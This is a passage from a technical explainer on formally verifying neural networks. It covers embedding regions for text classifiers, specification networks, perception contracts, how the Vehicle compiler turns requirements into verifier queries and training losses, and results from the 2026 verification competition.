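Casadio and colleagues then checked whether the cubes contained any other sentences. They generated new versions of the training sentences by adding typing errors, repeating or deleting words, and changing the word order. They also used a language model to rephrase the medical questions. Of 144,500 new robot questions, 2,821 (1.95 per cent) fell inside a cube, as did 10 of 11,209 new medical questions. The proofs were correct but covered almost none of the sentences a user might type.

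Larger cubes contained more sentences but were much harder to verify. With ε = 0.05, the cubes contained 38.47 per cent of the new robot questions and 28.49 per cent of the new medical ones, but ERAN verified none of the cubes for robot questions and only 5 per cent of those for medical questions.

As a partial remedy, Casadio and colleagues let the sentences determine the shape of the region. They took a training sentence, generated several variants, and drew a box around all their vectors, rotated to fit tightly. They also trained classifiers to resist attacks inside these boxes. The table compares the boxes with the tiny cubes, using Marabou's results for the boxes because Marabou verified more of them than ERAN did.

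| Region and classifier | New robot questions inside a region | Robot regions verified | New medical questions inside a region | Medical regions verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes with ε = 0.005, ordinary training (ERAN) | 1.95% | 88.67% | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Boxes around variants, ordinary training (Marabou) | 47.67% | 11.69% | 28.74% | 61.57% |
| Boxes around variants, adversarial training (Marabou) | 47.67% | 45.12% | 28.74% | 82.24% |

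The boxes are a real improvement, but the 47.67 and 28.74 per cent of new sentences that fall inside them include sentences in boxes that Marabou failed to verify. The share that a proof covers is probably well below those figures. The test sentences also came partly from the same kinds of edits that produced the boxes, so sentences from real users may fall outside more often.

A region can also contain sentences that it shouldn't. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" One rephrasing, "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", dropped the question of whether the chatbot is human. If that sentence's vector lies inside a verified box, the classifier is guaranteed to label it wrongly. A region for text can therefore be both too large and too small, and the engineer can only estimate by how much by testing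 samples of sentences.

### Specification networks

Xie and colleagues propose using a second neural network to express the part of a requirement that nobody can write as a formula. They call it a specification network. For the stop sign, let f be the network that drives the car and g a network trained only to recognise stop signs. The requirement becomes

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

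for every image x. A verifier can work with this statement because it refers only to the inputs and outputs of two networks. Xie and colleagues named their language for such statements NeSAL. Cordeiro and colleagues list NeSAL as having no implementation, but Xie and colleagues did build a prototype verifier for it by extending Marabou.

Xie and colleagues tested the prototype on handwritten digits and German traffic signs. In one test, the main network had to give the same answer as the specification network whenever the latter recognised a certain class. All the traffic-sign networks satisfied this requirement. The verifier found a counterexample for every digit network except in one case, where it ran out of time. The main networks had only three hidden layers of 10 or 12 neurons, and the traffic-sign images were only 16 pixels wide. Xie and colleagues suspect that this low resolution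 explains the success on traffic signs.

A specification network can also exclude meaningless images from the verifier's search. Xie and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. It reproduces images well if they resemble its training data and badly otherwise, so they restricted the requirement to images that it reproduced with a small error. The counterexamples for the digit networks looked much more like handwriting under this restriction than without it, when they were often random noise and none looked close to a real digit.

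This approach adds the assumption that the specification network g is correct. If g misses a stop sign behind a branch, the requirement places no condition on f for that image, so f can drive the car past the sign and still pass verification. A network g that always answered "no" would make every f pass. To rule out such errors, an engineer would have to show that g answers "yes" for every picture of a stop sign, and nobody could write that kind of statement as a formula for f either.

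The assumption is still useful if f and g tend to make different mistakes. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f and preferably giving it a different architecture. They also suggest that regulators or testing bodies could supply specification networks. Developers would then have a common reference, but any mistake in it would affect every system they checked against it.

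### Perception contracts

A perception contract avoids describing images altogether. It states how wrong a network's reading of the world may be. For each true state of the world, such as a car's real distance from the centre of its lane, the contract gives the set of estimates that the perception network may return. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it by two conditions:

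- **Conformance:** for every true state in a chosen safe region, and in every environment under consideration, the network's estimate belongs to the set that the contract allows.
- **Correctness:** whichever allowed estimate the controller receives, its response keeps the system in the safe region.

The car in the cross-wind already has a contract of this kind. Its sensor may return any value within 0.25 metres of the true position, and the limits in Φ allow for that error. If a camera and a neural network replaced the sensor, the proof that the car stays on the road could remain unchanged. The engineer would need a new conformance argument showing that the camera's estimate is within 0.25 metres of the true position in rain, in fog and at night.

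A perception contract adds the assumption that the network's errors in use stay within the limits that held in the tests. Researchers check this conformance on data because nobody can prove it for all real weather. But they can prove correctness, because it concerns distances and speeds rather than pixels.

Miao and colleagues give some evidence of how the assumption can fail. They simulated a car with adaptive cruise control that used one network to detect vehicles and another to detect lanes, and took 45 scenarios in which perception errors led to a safety violation. They then added a step that works backwards from each estimate to the true states that could have produced it, and makes the controller act on the riskiest one. This prevented the violation in 33 scenarios. They suggest that conformance failed in the other 12, because they had learned the set of possible states from data and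 it may not have included the true one.

Engineers can also use a contract to find the conditions in which a system shouldn't operate. In *Refining Perception Contracts*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) studied an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates. Their algorithm refines the contract using both data and the safety requirement, and identifies the states and environments in which the manoeuvre is safe. It can also find conditions that might make the manoeuvre unsafe, such as a low sun. An operator could then forbid camera landings at those times without having to define what a runway looks like in pixels.

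A specification network allows a proof about every image, but the proof relies on a second network to determine what each image shows. With a perception contract, less of the argument is formally verified, because the proof covers the car or aircraft and the claim about images rests on testing. When a system's perception estimates a measurable quantity such as distance, the contract has the advantage that engineers can compare the network's estimates with measurements.

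### Different uses of "embedding gap"

Authors use "embedding gap" for several related problems. In the 2025 Vehicle paper, it means the lack of a practical method for the embedding lemma. In the paper on Vehicle's compiler, Daggitt and colleagues use it more narrowly for the change from the specification's variables to the network's. Casadio and colleagues use it both for the fact that many vectors correspond to no sentence and for cases where the embedding e maps sentences with different meanings to nearby vectors.

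In their comparison of tools, Cordeiro and colleagues credit only Vehicle with addressing the embedding gap. That is fair for embeddings that the compiler can invert, such as the car's. It doesn't mean that Vehicle can determine whether two sentences have the same meaning, which no compiler could do from a specification that doesn't define meaning. The embedding gap also doesn't include an engineer's mistake in writing e, or the rounding errors and file conversion that can make the running network differ from the verified one.

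### Whether the requirement is right

The requirement can be wrong even when the embedding is exact. The model of the cross-wind problem treats the car as a point, so a real car 1.8 metres wide could satisfy Ψ with its centre on the edge of the road and 0.9 metres hanging over.

To correct this, the engineer has to keep the centre of the car within 2.1 metres of the centre line. The limit on the readings in Φ falls from 3.25 to 2.35 metres, and the limit on the controller falls from 1.25 to 0.35. In Ξ, the largest input falls from 0.90625 to 0.79375. The embedding function stays the same, and the embedding lemma is true for both versions, so checking the translation would not have revealed the mistake.

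## From the statement to a verifier query

A verifier only answers questions about whether some input satisfies a given list of constraints. The car's specification, however, applies to every pair of readings, in metres, and calls the network inside a formula. Vehicle's compiler has to turn the specification into such questions without changing what counts as a failure.

### The car's two queries

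Write r₀ for the current reading, r₁ for the previous one, f for the network and e for the rescaling, (r + 4) / 8. The property is

for all r₀ and r₁ between −3.25 and 3.25, −1.25 < f(e(r₀), e(r₁)) + 2r₀ − r₁ < 1.25

A "for all" statement is false exactly when it has an exception, so the compiler negates the statement and sets up a search for one. It pushes the "not" inwards until it reaches the comparisons, turning "and" into "or" and "<" into "≥" on the way. The limits on the readings stay as they are, because an exception has to be a plausible pair of readings. The search is now for r₀ and r₁ between −3.25 and 3.25 with

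f(e(r₀), e(r₁)) + 2r₀ − r₁ ≤ −1.25, or f(e(r₀), e(r₁)) + 2r₀ − r₁ ≥ 1.25

Next, the compiler removes the call to the network. It introduces new variables, x₀ and x₁ for the network's inputs and y for its output, and writes y where the call stood. It also records what the inputs must equal:

x₀ = (r₀ + 4) / 8 and x₁ = (r₁ + 4) / 8

The readings in metres are still there, and the compiler removes them with the algebra from the last section. It solves these equations for r₀ and r₁ and substitutes the solutions everywhere. The limits on the readings become the familiar 0.09375 and 0.90625, and y + 2r₀ − r₁ becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y − 4. Adding 4 to −1.25 and to 1.25 gives

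16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75, or 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25

Each query that Vehicle writes for Marabou is a plain list of constraints that must all hold together. The "or" therefore produces two queries:

```
0.09375 <= x0 <= 0.90625        0.09375 <= x0 <= 0.90625
0.09375 <= x1 <= 0.90625        0.09375 <= x1 <= 0.90625
16 x0 - 8 x1 + y <= 2.75        16 x0 - 8 x1 + y >= 5.25
```

Daggitt and colleagues print both queries in the 2025 Vehicle paper, with the last line on the right multiplied by −1. The car's property holds exactly when neither query has a solution.

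A hypothetical controller that cancels the forecast perfectly outputs −(2r₀ − r₁), or −16x₀ + 8x₁ + 4 in terms of the inputs. Then 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y equals 4 for every input, so neither query has a solution. For a second hypothetical controller that always returns 0, the verifier might report x₀ = x₁ = 0.9, where 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y is 7.2. Vehicle converts these values back into two readings of 3.2 metres, which means that the car was at the edge of the road for both readings and the controller made no correction.

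### Recombining the answers

A property can also join several quantified statements. An example in Vehicle's manual requires a network's output to be at least 0.5 for every input and at least 0.75 for some input. The compiler turns this property into a tree with "and" at the top and a query at the end of each branch. In one query, the verifier searches for an output below 0.5. The compiler marks this query as negated because a solution would make that half of the property false. In the other, which is not negated, the verifier searches for an output of at least 0.75. The property is true if the negated query has no solution and the other has one.

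Vehicle saves this tree as a plan file next to the queries. After the verifier has run, Vehicle uses the plan to work out whether the original property is true. It stores any counterexamples, or inputs that prove an "exists" statement, in a separate folder. If the verifier stops without an answer on one of the car's two queries and finds no solution to the other, the property remains unproved.

The number of queries depends on how many ways a property can fail. According to the manual, the number tends to rise with "if" expressions, with "and" under a "forall", and with "or" under an "exists". The car's double inequality is an "and" under a "forall", so it produced two queries. A digit classifier's correct label must score higher than nine others, so each image has nine ways to fail.

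VNN-LIB permits "or" inside a query, so the split is not always necessary. In their paper on the compiler, Daggitt and colleagues describe a step that merges alternatives that give the same solutions for the problem-space variables. The car's two alternatives meet this condition, so they could share one VNN-LIB query.

### Why the problem-space variables have to go

General-purpose solvers have a standard query format, SMT-LIB, and a compiler that targets it can skip the algebra. Daggitt and colleagues show the difference with a small network f that has two inputs and one output. The specification requires that there exist positive numbers a₀ and a₁ for which f(a₀ + a₁, a₀ − a₁) is positive.

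| | SMT-LIB | VNN-LIB |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | a₀, a₁, x₀, x₁, y | x₀, x₁, y |
| Link between a and x | x₀ = a₀ + a₁, x₁ = a₀ − a₁ | None, as the compiler has already solved these equations |
| Constraints | a₀ > 0, a₁ > 0, y > 0 | 0.5(x₀ + x₁) > 0, 0.5(x₀ − x₁) > 0, y > 0 |
| Network | Formulas inside the query | A separate file |

In SMT-LIB the compiler can declare as many variables as it likes, so it copies the two equations into the query and leaves the solver to deal with them. VNN-LIB allows only variables that belong to the network. Most network verifiers push ranges of values through the network from its inputs, and a variable such as a₀, which is not an input, has no place in that calculation. The compiler has to solve the equations itself:

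a₀ = 0.5(x₀ + x₁) and a₁ = 0.5(x₀ − x₁)

Separate ranges for each input can't replace the conditions on a₀ and a₁. The values x₀ = 1 and x₁ = 2 are each possible, but together they give a₁ = −0.5, which the specification excludes.

Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of unknowns in the worst case. A network for small images of handwritten digits has 784 inputs, and 784 cubed is about 480 million. The compiler avoids most of this work by treating a whole image as one variable where possible. In a robustness property, the altered image usually goes straight into the network, so the compiler has one equation between two images and replaces one image with the other throughout in a single step. If it finds no equation for the whole image, it tries the rows, then the individual pixels.

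The compiler also merges network calls whose inputs must be equal. The property "f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1" calls the network twice, and a literal translation would give the verifier two copies to reason about, which can make its running time grow exponentially. The compiler merges calls after the algebra because two inputs can be written differently and still be equal. For example, a specification with f(u), f(v) and the condition u = v needs only one copy.

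Copies of the network in a query can't always be merged. Monotonicity, which requires that a larger input never give a smaller output, compares the network's outputs at two different inputs, so the query has to contain the network twice.

### What the compiler rejects

Some specifications have no equivalent set of queries. One is the earlier example of an "exists" inside a "forall", which requires that for every y there is an input x with f(x) = y. To confirm a counterexample, a verifier would have to find a y and then prove that no input x produces it, but a query can only express a search.

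An engineer can write such a property without noticing. Daggitt, Atkey and colleagues (2023), in *Compiling Higher-Order Specifications to SMT Solvers*, give the example of a function `inRange y`, which is true if some input produces y. The property `inRange 0 and inRange 1` compiles without trouble, since it amounts to two separate searches. But `forall y . inRange y` is the forbidden combination, although the word "exists" appears only in the definition of `inRange`, which may be hundreds of lines away. Vehicle's manual has a version that contains no "exists" at all:

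```
forall x . not (forall x . f x != y)
```

with an outer quantifier over y in place of the first x. "Not every x misses y" means the same as "some x hits y", so the compiler has to reject it too. An "exists" over the positions in a list is harmless, because the compiler can write out every position and join the results with "or".

The compiler also stops if it can't solve for the problem-space variables, as with the averaged pixels in the last section. The 2025 Vehicle paper mentions Fourier–Motzkin elimination, a method for removing a variable from inequalities by pairing each of its lower limits with each of its upper limits. In principle this could handle averaging. If a and b lie between 0 and 1 and x is their average, the method leaves the single condition that x lies between 0 and 1. But pairing the limits can make the number of constraints grow very quickly, and the algorithm in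 the later compiler paper doesn't include an elimination step.

A third obstacle is the verifier. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, in which variables may be added and multiplied by constants, so Vehicle rejects products of quantified variables. The algorithm can carry non-linear constraints through to VNN-LIB, so this restriction, unlike the other two obstacles, could disappear as verifiers improve.

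Vehicle doesn't check whether the verifier supports the layers in the network file, so a specification can compile without an error even if the verifier can't process the network.

### How the type-checker explains a rejection

Some Vehicle specifications run to more than 300 lines, so the error message "unsupported quantifiers" alone is little help. Z3, a widely used general-purpose solver, gives messages of this kind. It expands every function in the specification before checking the result, and by then the line each quantifier came from is no longer recorded.

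Vehicle uses its type-checker to find the cause. An engineer writes the type `Bool` for a true-or-false expression, and the compiler adds two hidden labels to it. One records which quantifiers the expression contains: none, only "forall", only "exists", both side by side, or one inside the other. The other records whether the expression uses its quantified variables linearly. Number types also carry the linearity label. Every operation has a rule for combining labels. For instance, "not" swaps "forall" and "exists", and multiplying two linear expressions gives a non-linear one.

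The manual's example, with the variables named properly, is

```
forall y . not (forall x . f x != y)
```

The comparison `f x != y` starts with the label "none". The inner quantifier changes it to "forall", and "not" changes that to "exists". Applying the outer "forall" to the "exists" label gives "one inside the other", which no verifier supports.

Each label also records where in the file it changed. For `forall y . inRange y`, the error message gives the line and column of the "exists", the call to `inRange` that brought it in, and the outer "forall" it conflicts with. The engineer doesn't have to write or even know about the labels.

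The analysis sometimes labels a linear expression non-linear. Daggitt and colleagues give the example `[x * x, 0] ! 1 <= 1`, which selects the second item of a list and checks that it is at most 1. The second item is 0, so x × x doesn't affect the result, but the type-checker labels the expression non-linear because it doesn't determine which item is selected. A compiler could reject such specifications and make the engineer rewrite them. Alternatively, it could run the analysis only after compilation has failed, which would accept every valid specification but occasionally produce a misleading error message.

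### How long compilation takes

Daggitt and colleagues timed the compiler on a laptop processor, averaging ten runs and subtracting the time for ordinary type-checking. It turned all ten properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks into 42 queries in 0.470 seconds. These properties are in physical units such as radians and metres per second, so the compiler had to eliminate the rescaling each time. The time to produce the queries hardly matters compared with the time allowed for verification, which was up to 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem in the 2026 verification competition.

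Two other tests varied the network's input size from 100 to 6,000 numbers, one using a specification of robustness around an example and the other a specification of monotonicity. In both, compilation time grew in proportion to the number of inputs. No compiler could scale better, because the number of constraints in the query also grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

To find out how much the whole-image shortcut contributed, Daggitt and colleagues switched it off, so that the compiler compared images pixel by pixel. For robustness, compilation soon became impractically slow, even for fairly small networks. The good results therefore depend on specifications that pass whole images to the network. A specification that rearranged individual pixels first would force the compiler back to the slow method. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that this method's worst case is infeasible for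 large inputs, but they regard such specifications as rare. The largest image classifier in the 2026 competition has about 25 times as many inputs as the largest network tested, so linear growth at that size is an extrapolation.

The paper argues informally that the translation is correct and leaves a full formal proof of the algorithm to future work. Such a proof was infeasible for a long time, partly because it needs an exact definition of what a query means.

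### What a query means in VNN-LIB 2.0

Unlike an SMT-LIB query, which contains the whole problem, a VNN-LIB query relies on a separate ONNX file for the network. This lets the verifier work on the file that will actually run, but it also makes the meaning of the query depend on the meaning of the file, and ONNX has no formal semantics. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format had announced no release date by 2026. ONNX also keeps changing, so a definition tied to one version would soon be out of date.

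Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, deal with this by defining the query language in terms of a "network theory". This is a list of everything that a network format must supply before a query can have a meaning. The list includes

- the types of number in the format, and the set of values that each type stands for
- a way to refer to the output of any node in a network
- the mathematical function that a network file computes
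- the exact behaviour of comparison and arithmetic on these numbers

With these in place, the meaning of a query fits in one line. For given networks, the query is true if

there are inputs X such that every assertion holds when the networks run on X

If a new version of ONNX adds a number type, the network theory needs updating, but the definition of VNN-LIB stays the same. Roy and colleagues also wrote the whole standard in Agda, which checks that its parts are consistent with each other.

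The network theory separates the two problems, only one of which is solved. Someone proving a compiler correct can now take "the function that the file computes" as given and reason exactly about everything else. The unsolved problem is that ONNX still has no official definition of that function.

VNN-LIB 2.0 also lets the engineer specify which arithmetic a query assumes. Networks run on floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, but many verifiers calculate as if the numbers were exact. In version 1.0, the engineer could not indicate which was meant. In version 2.0, the engineer can declare a network's inputs and outputs as `float32`, for example, and the verifier must then respect that type's rounding. The engineer can instead declare them as `real`, which permits exact arithmetic, and accept that the answer may be wrong for the network as it runs.

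Other additions let a query name several networks and constrain values inside them. A query can also state that two declared networks refer to the same file, which a monotonicity query needs, or that they have the same structure with different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. The verifier can then reuse results from one network when analyzing the other. When engineers merged networks into a single file under version 1.0, the verifier had no information that the two halves were related.

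### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The 2026 competition was the first to use VNN-LIB 2.0. Every benchmark in the main track was available in both version 1.0 and version 2.0, while four benchmarks in a smaller second track were available only in 2.0. Three of these four use features that version 1.0 lacked: non-linear constraints for a car's cruise control, pairs of ACAS Xu networks with the same structure, and monotonicity of ACAS Xu. Ladner and colleagues report that the tools handled most of the new format and used the old one when they encountered features they didn't support.

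Thirteen tools took part. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. The table gives results for the three highest-scoring tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that the organisers use as a baseline.

| Tool | Problems solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
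| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The winner solved 94 per cent of the problems and had one answer marked wrong or lacking a counterexample. Vibecheck came second, although two researchers had built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

SuperSimple searches for a counterexample by gradient descent, then makes one proof attempt without splitting the region. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Finding a counterexample is often easy, and verifiers have improved mostly at proving that none exists.

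The 94 per cent figure does not predict results on a new network, because entrants could tune their tools to the benchmarks beforehand and people who propose benchmarks tend to choose problems that some entrant might solve within the time limit. A better guide comes from six image classifiers that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained to be easy to prove robust. He gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness questions about them, and it left 2,994 undecided, or 5 per cent. For one of the wider networks, it left 14 per cent undecided. He chose 60 of those questions for the competition, giving extra weight to the slow ones.

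The organisers also tightened their check on counterexamples. They run each reported input through the network with standard software and compare the result with the query. In earlier years they allowed a small tolerance on the constraints, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample slightly outside the permitted region, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the input had to satisfy its constraints exactly. A counterexample whose output missed its limit by up to 0.0001 could still earn full points, but it no longer counted against another tool's proof.

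Marabou, the only verifier that Vehicle can run, was not among the thirteen entrants. Vehicle's manual describes no command for importing another verifier's answers, so an engineer who exports the queries to one of the leading tools has to combine the answers according to the tree and convert any counterexample back into metres.

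## From the statement to a training loss

A verifier can work with a statement that is either true or false, but gradient descent can't. Suppose a network's output for the input 0 has to be greater than 2. The requirement is false whether the output is 1.5 or 1.6, so its truth value doesn't show that 1.6 is better. *Property-Driven Training*, a chapter of the Vehicle tutorial, uses this example and replaces the truth value with a number that is positive when the requirement is false and negative when it is true. Here that number should be 2 minus the output, which falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as the output rises from 1.5 to 1.6 and so gives gradient descent a direction. The tutorial instead prints the output minus 2, and minimising that would push the output below 2. Mistakes like this are easy to make by hand, which is a good reason to let a compiler write the loss.

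### Separating the region from the behaviour

Daggitt and colleagues outline how Vehicle compiles a property into a loss. The compiler first uses its type-checker to separate conditions that concern only the quantified variables from those that concern the network's behaviour. In the car's property, the limits of −3.25 and 3.25 on the readings don't involve the network, so they define the region in which training looks for violations. The condition on the output and the forecast does involve the network, so a differentiable logic turns it into arithmetic.

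With a separate region, the penalty for breaking Q counts in full everywhere inside that region. The compiler could instead have turned the whole property into arithmetic, since "if P then Q" means "not P, or Q", but some logics translate "or" as multiplication. The penalty would then be multiplied by the distance from each reading to its limits. At a reading of 3.2 metres, one of those distances is 0.05, so the penalty would almost vanish near the edge of the road, where the car is in most danger.

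Vehicle gives its search procedure one lower and one upper limit for each number, so the region is a box. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) also use boxes in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, but describe a case that doesn't fit. They trained a network to steer a gliding drone. In the drone's original requirements, the limits on its height depended on its horizontal position, which no box can express. A verifier can handle such limits if they are linear, so the loss and the query could cover different inputs for a property like this.

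### DL2's rules

DL2 is one of the logics that Vehicle offers for training. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) sets out its rules alongside those of several other logics. In DL2's original form, a loss of 0 means "true", and larger losses mean worse violations.

| Formula | Loss |
|---|---|
| a ≤ b | max(a − b, 0) |
| a ≠ b | a positive constant c if a = b, otherwise 0 |
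| A and B | loss of A + loss of B |
| A or B | loss of A × loss of B |

Addition suits "and" because two non-negative losses add up to 0 only if both are 0. Multiplication suits "or" because a product is 0 if either factor is 0. The strict comparison a < b is short for "a ≤ b and a ≠ b".

One of the ACAS Xu requirements shows how "or" becomes part of a loss. When the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" must not get the highest score, which in these networks marks the worst advice. Its score must therefore be lower than at least one of the other four. Suppose it scores 0.9 and the others score 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The four comparisons fail by 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and the loss is their product, 0.056. If training raises the 0.7 above 0.9, the loss becomes 0 whatever the other three scores are.

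DL2 has no rule for "not", so it moves each "not" inwards to the comparisons, where "not (a ≤ b)" becomes "b < a". Producing a query involves the same step, but the query starts from the negated property, whereas the loss starts from the property as the engineer wrote it.

### The car's loss

Write s for the output plus twice the current reading minus the previous reading. The car's property requires −1.25 < s < 1.25, which is two comparisons joined by "and". DL2 turns it into

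max(−1.25 − s, 0) + max(s − 1.25, 0)

plus the constant c if s is exactly at a limit. With a current reading of 2 and a previous reading of 1, the forecast is 3, and the loss depends on the output as follows.

| Output | s | Loss | Change in loss per unit of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| −2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| −5 | −2 | 0.75 | −1 |

Gradient descent lowers the output in the first row, leaves it unchanged in the second and raises it in the third. The slope drops to 0 once s is within the limits, so the loss does not push s further inside them to leave a margin.

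To see how the loss changes the weights, consider a controller with a single weight w that outputs −w times the forecast, so that s is (1 − w) times the forecast. At w = 1/3, the readings 2 and 1 give an output of −1 and the loss of 0.75 from the table. The gradient with respect to w is −3, so nine gradient descent steps with a learning rate of 0.01 raise w to about 0.60 and reduce the loss for these readings to 0.

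This controller still fails badly for other readings. A current reading of 3.25 and a previous reading of −3.25 are both within the limits, but they give a forecast of 9.75. At w = 0.60, s ≈ 3.9 and the loss is about 2.6. The property covers every pair of readings in the region, so training has to use the loss at the worst pair.

### The combined objective

With L for the ordinary prediction loss and ℓ for the logical loss, property-driven training looks for weights that minimise

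average over the examples (x, y) of [ L(x, y) + λ × max ℓ(x′) ]

where the maximum is over all points x′ in the region. The number λ sets how much the requirement counts against the data.

In Vehicle's manual, the same objective is α times the prediction loss plus (1 − α) times the logical loss, with α = 0.5 in the example. Dividing by α gives the formula above with λ = (1 − α)/α, so α = 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, and α = 0.9 to λ = 1/9.

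In Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, the worst case is the largest prediction loss near an example. Here the prediction loss is computed at the example itself, and a second term encodes the property the engineer wrote. A robustness property covers a different region for each example, but the car's region is fixed, so its compiled loss needs only the network as input. Because this loss also needs no labels, it can correct the controller in situations for which nobody has recorded the right response. According to Daggitt and colleagues, engineers can also use the logical loss in reinforcement learning, or to fine-tune a network after ordinary training.

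Using the worst pair makes a large difference for the one-weight controller. At w = 1/3, the worst loss in the region is 5.25 and its gradient is −9.75. Training on this loss alone with a learning rate of 0.01 brings w to about 0.92 in six steps, and the controller then satisfies the property for every pair of readings.

### Searching for the worst point

The worst pair was easy to find for a controller with one weight. For a real network, finding the exact maximum would mean solving the verifier's problem of whether the property holds, and training would have to solve it again after every change to the weights. Training therefore uses the worst point that a quick search can find.

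The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It holds the weights fixed and changes the inputs:

1. Start at a random point in the region.
2. Work out how the logical loss changes with each input, and move the inputs a step in the direction that raises it.
3. If an input has left the region, return it to the nearest limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then start again from other points.

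The search goes uphill, despite its name. For example, for the controller with w = 1/3, the search could start at a current reading of 2 and a previous reading of 1, and move each reading by 1 metre at a time.

| Step | Current reading | Previous reading | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 3.25 | −1 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3.25 | −2 | 4.42 |
| 4 | 3.25 | −3 | 5.08 |
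| 5 | 3.25 | −3.25 | 5.25 |

In step 2 the current reading would have reached 4, but the projection returned it to 3.25. The search ends at the worst pair in the region.

Vehicle's default search uses ten samples and five steps, and chooses the step size from the limits of the region. Like the example, it uses only the sign of each gradient, a technique called the fast gradient sign method. Flinkow and colleagues searched harder, with 20 steps and 30 restarts for a classifier of handwritten digits, and 50 steps and 80 restarts for the drone. They used a modified version of AutoPGD because the success of ordinary PGD depends strongly on settings such as the step size. Their experiments took more than 26 hours in total.

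A search with DL2's loss cannot move from a starting point where the property holds, because the loss and its slope are both 0 there. When the one-weight controller has reached w = 0.85, it violates the property only in two opposite corners that make up 2.4 per cent of the region's area. Ten random starting points all miss those corners in nearly four cases out of five. The logical loss is then 0 although the property is false, and taking more steps from the same points would not help. With 80 starting points, the search would find a violation about 85 per cent of the time.

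Training repeats the search many times, so for two inputs it would probably find the corners eventually. But a network with hundreds of inputs can fail in a far smaller share of its input region. A logic whose values continue below 0 when the property is true, as in the tutorial's example of 2 minus the output, gives the search a direction from almost any starting point.

Engineers can replace the default search with their own, which Vehicle calls a sampler. For an "exists" property, the sampler looks for the lowest loss instead of the highest, since one good input is enough. A sampler can also return several losses, which Vehicle combines into one. If it adds them, ten violations of 0.75 give a loss of 7.5, so the requirement weighs ten times as much as it would if only the worst violation counted.

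### Setting λ

The data and the requirement can disagree. Suppose the training data for the car contain the readings 2 and 1 with a recorded output of −1, perhaps from a careless driver. The property requires an output below −1.75. With squared error for the prediction loss, the total for an output y between −1.75 and −1 is

(y + 1)² + λ(y + 1.75)

With λ = 1, the value in the manual's example, the total is lowest at y = −1.5, a compromise between the two terms that breaks the requirement. With λ = 1.5, the lowest point moves to y = −1.75, where s is exactly 1.25. The property's strict inequality excludes that value too, but raising λ further doesn't move the output any lower. DL2's constant c doesn't help, since it adds a penalty at a single point and no slope around it.

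An engineer could train with a tighter limit, such as 1.1, and verify with 1.25. If the limit is a `@parameter`, the text of the specification doesn't change. The tighter requirement implies the looser one, so this doesn't reduce safety, but the loss and the query no longer express the same requirement.

Engineers can set λ by trial and error or let an algorithm adjust it. Flinkow and colleagues use GradNorm, which changes the weighting during training to keep the gradients of the two terms at comparable sizes. This adjustment does not depend on how serious a violation would be, which an engineer might want λ to reflect.

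### One conjunction in five logics

In 2025, Daggitt and colleagues listed five logics for Vehicle: DL2, Gödel, Product, Łukasiewicz and Yager. All except DL2 are fuzzy logics, which give each statement a degree of truth from 0 (false) to 1 (true). Subtracting this degree from 1 gives a loss.

Suppose that in the statement "A and B", A is true to degree 0.9 and B to degree 0.6. The table uses their shortfalls from full truth, 0.1 and 0.4, as the losses for A and B in DL2. The last two columns show how fast the combined loss grows with each shortfall, which determines how strongly training pushes the model to satisfy each condition.

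| Logic | Rule for "and", with degrees a and b | Loss | Slope for A | Slope for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL2 | Add the losses | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | a × b | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Yager, with r = 2 | max(1 − √((1 − a)² + (1 − b)²), 0) | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

With the Gödel logic, training works only on B until B is as true as A. Capucci and colleagues designed Quantitative Linear Logic to avoid this effect. With DL2, training works equally on A and B. Yager's logic has a parameter, r, that the engineer must choose. At r = 1 it is the same as Łukasiewicz's logic, and as r grows it approaches Gödel's.

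An engineer might want "and" to have three properties: repeating a condition changes nothing, the grouping of conditions doesn't matter, and improving any one condition improves the whole. Affeldt and colleagues cite a proof by Varnai and Dimarogonas that no logic can provide all three. Gödel's minimum lacks the third, and DL2's addition lacks the first, since writing a condition twice doubles its loss.

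The choice of logic affects the trained network. Flinkow and colleagues used five logics to train the drone's network on the same requirement. An attack found no violation in 82.81 to 95.31 per cent of test cases, depending on the logic, with DL2 highest. They also trained a digit classifier for robustness. It labelled 99.30 per cent of test images correctly when trained without a logical loss, 96.96 per cent with DL2 and 86.27 per cent with a fuzzy logic.

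### Equivalent specifications with different losses

Even with a fixed logic, the loss depends on how the engineer writes the property. If the car's specification were in centimetres, the same networks would satisfy it, but the violation of 0.75 would become 75, and the requirement would weigh 100 times as much against the same prediction loss.

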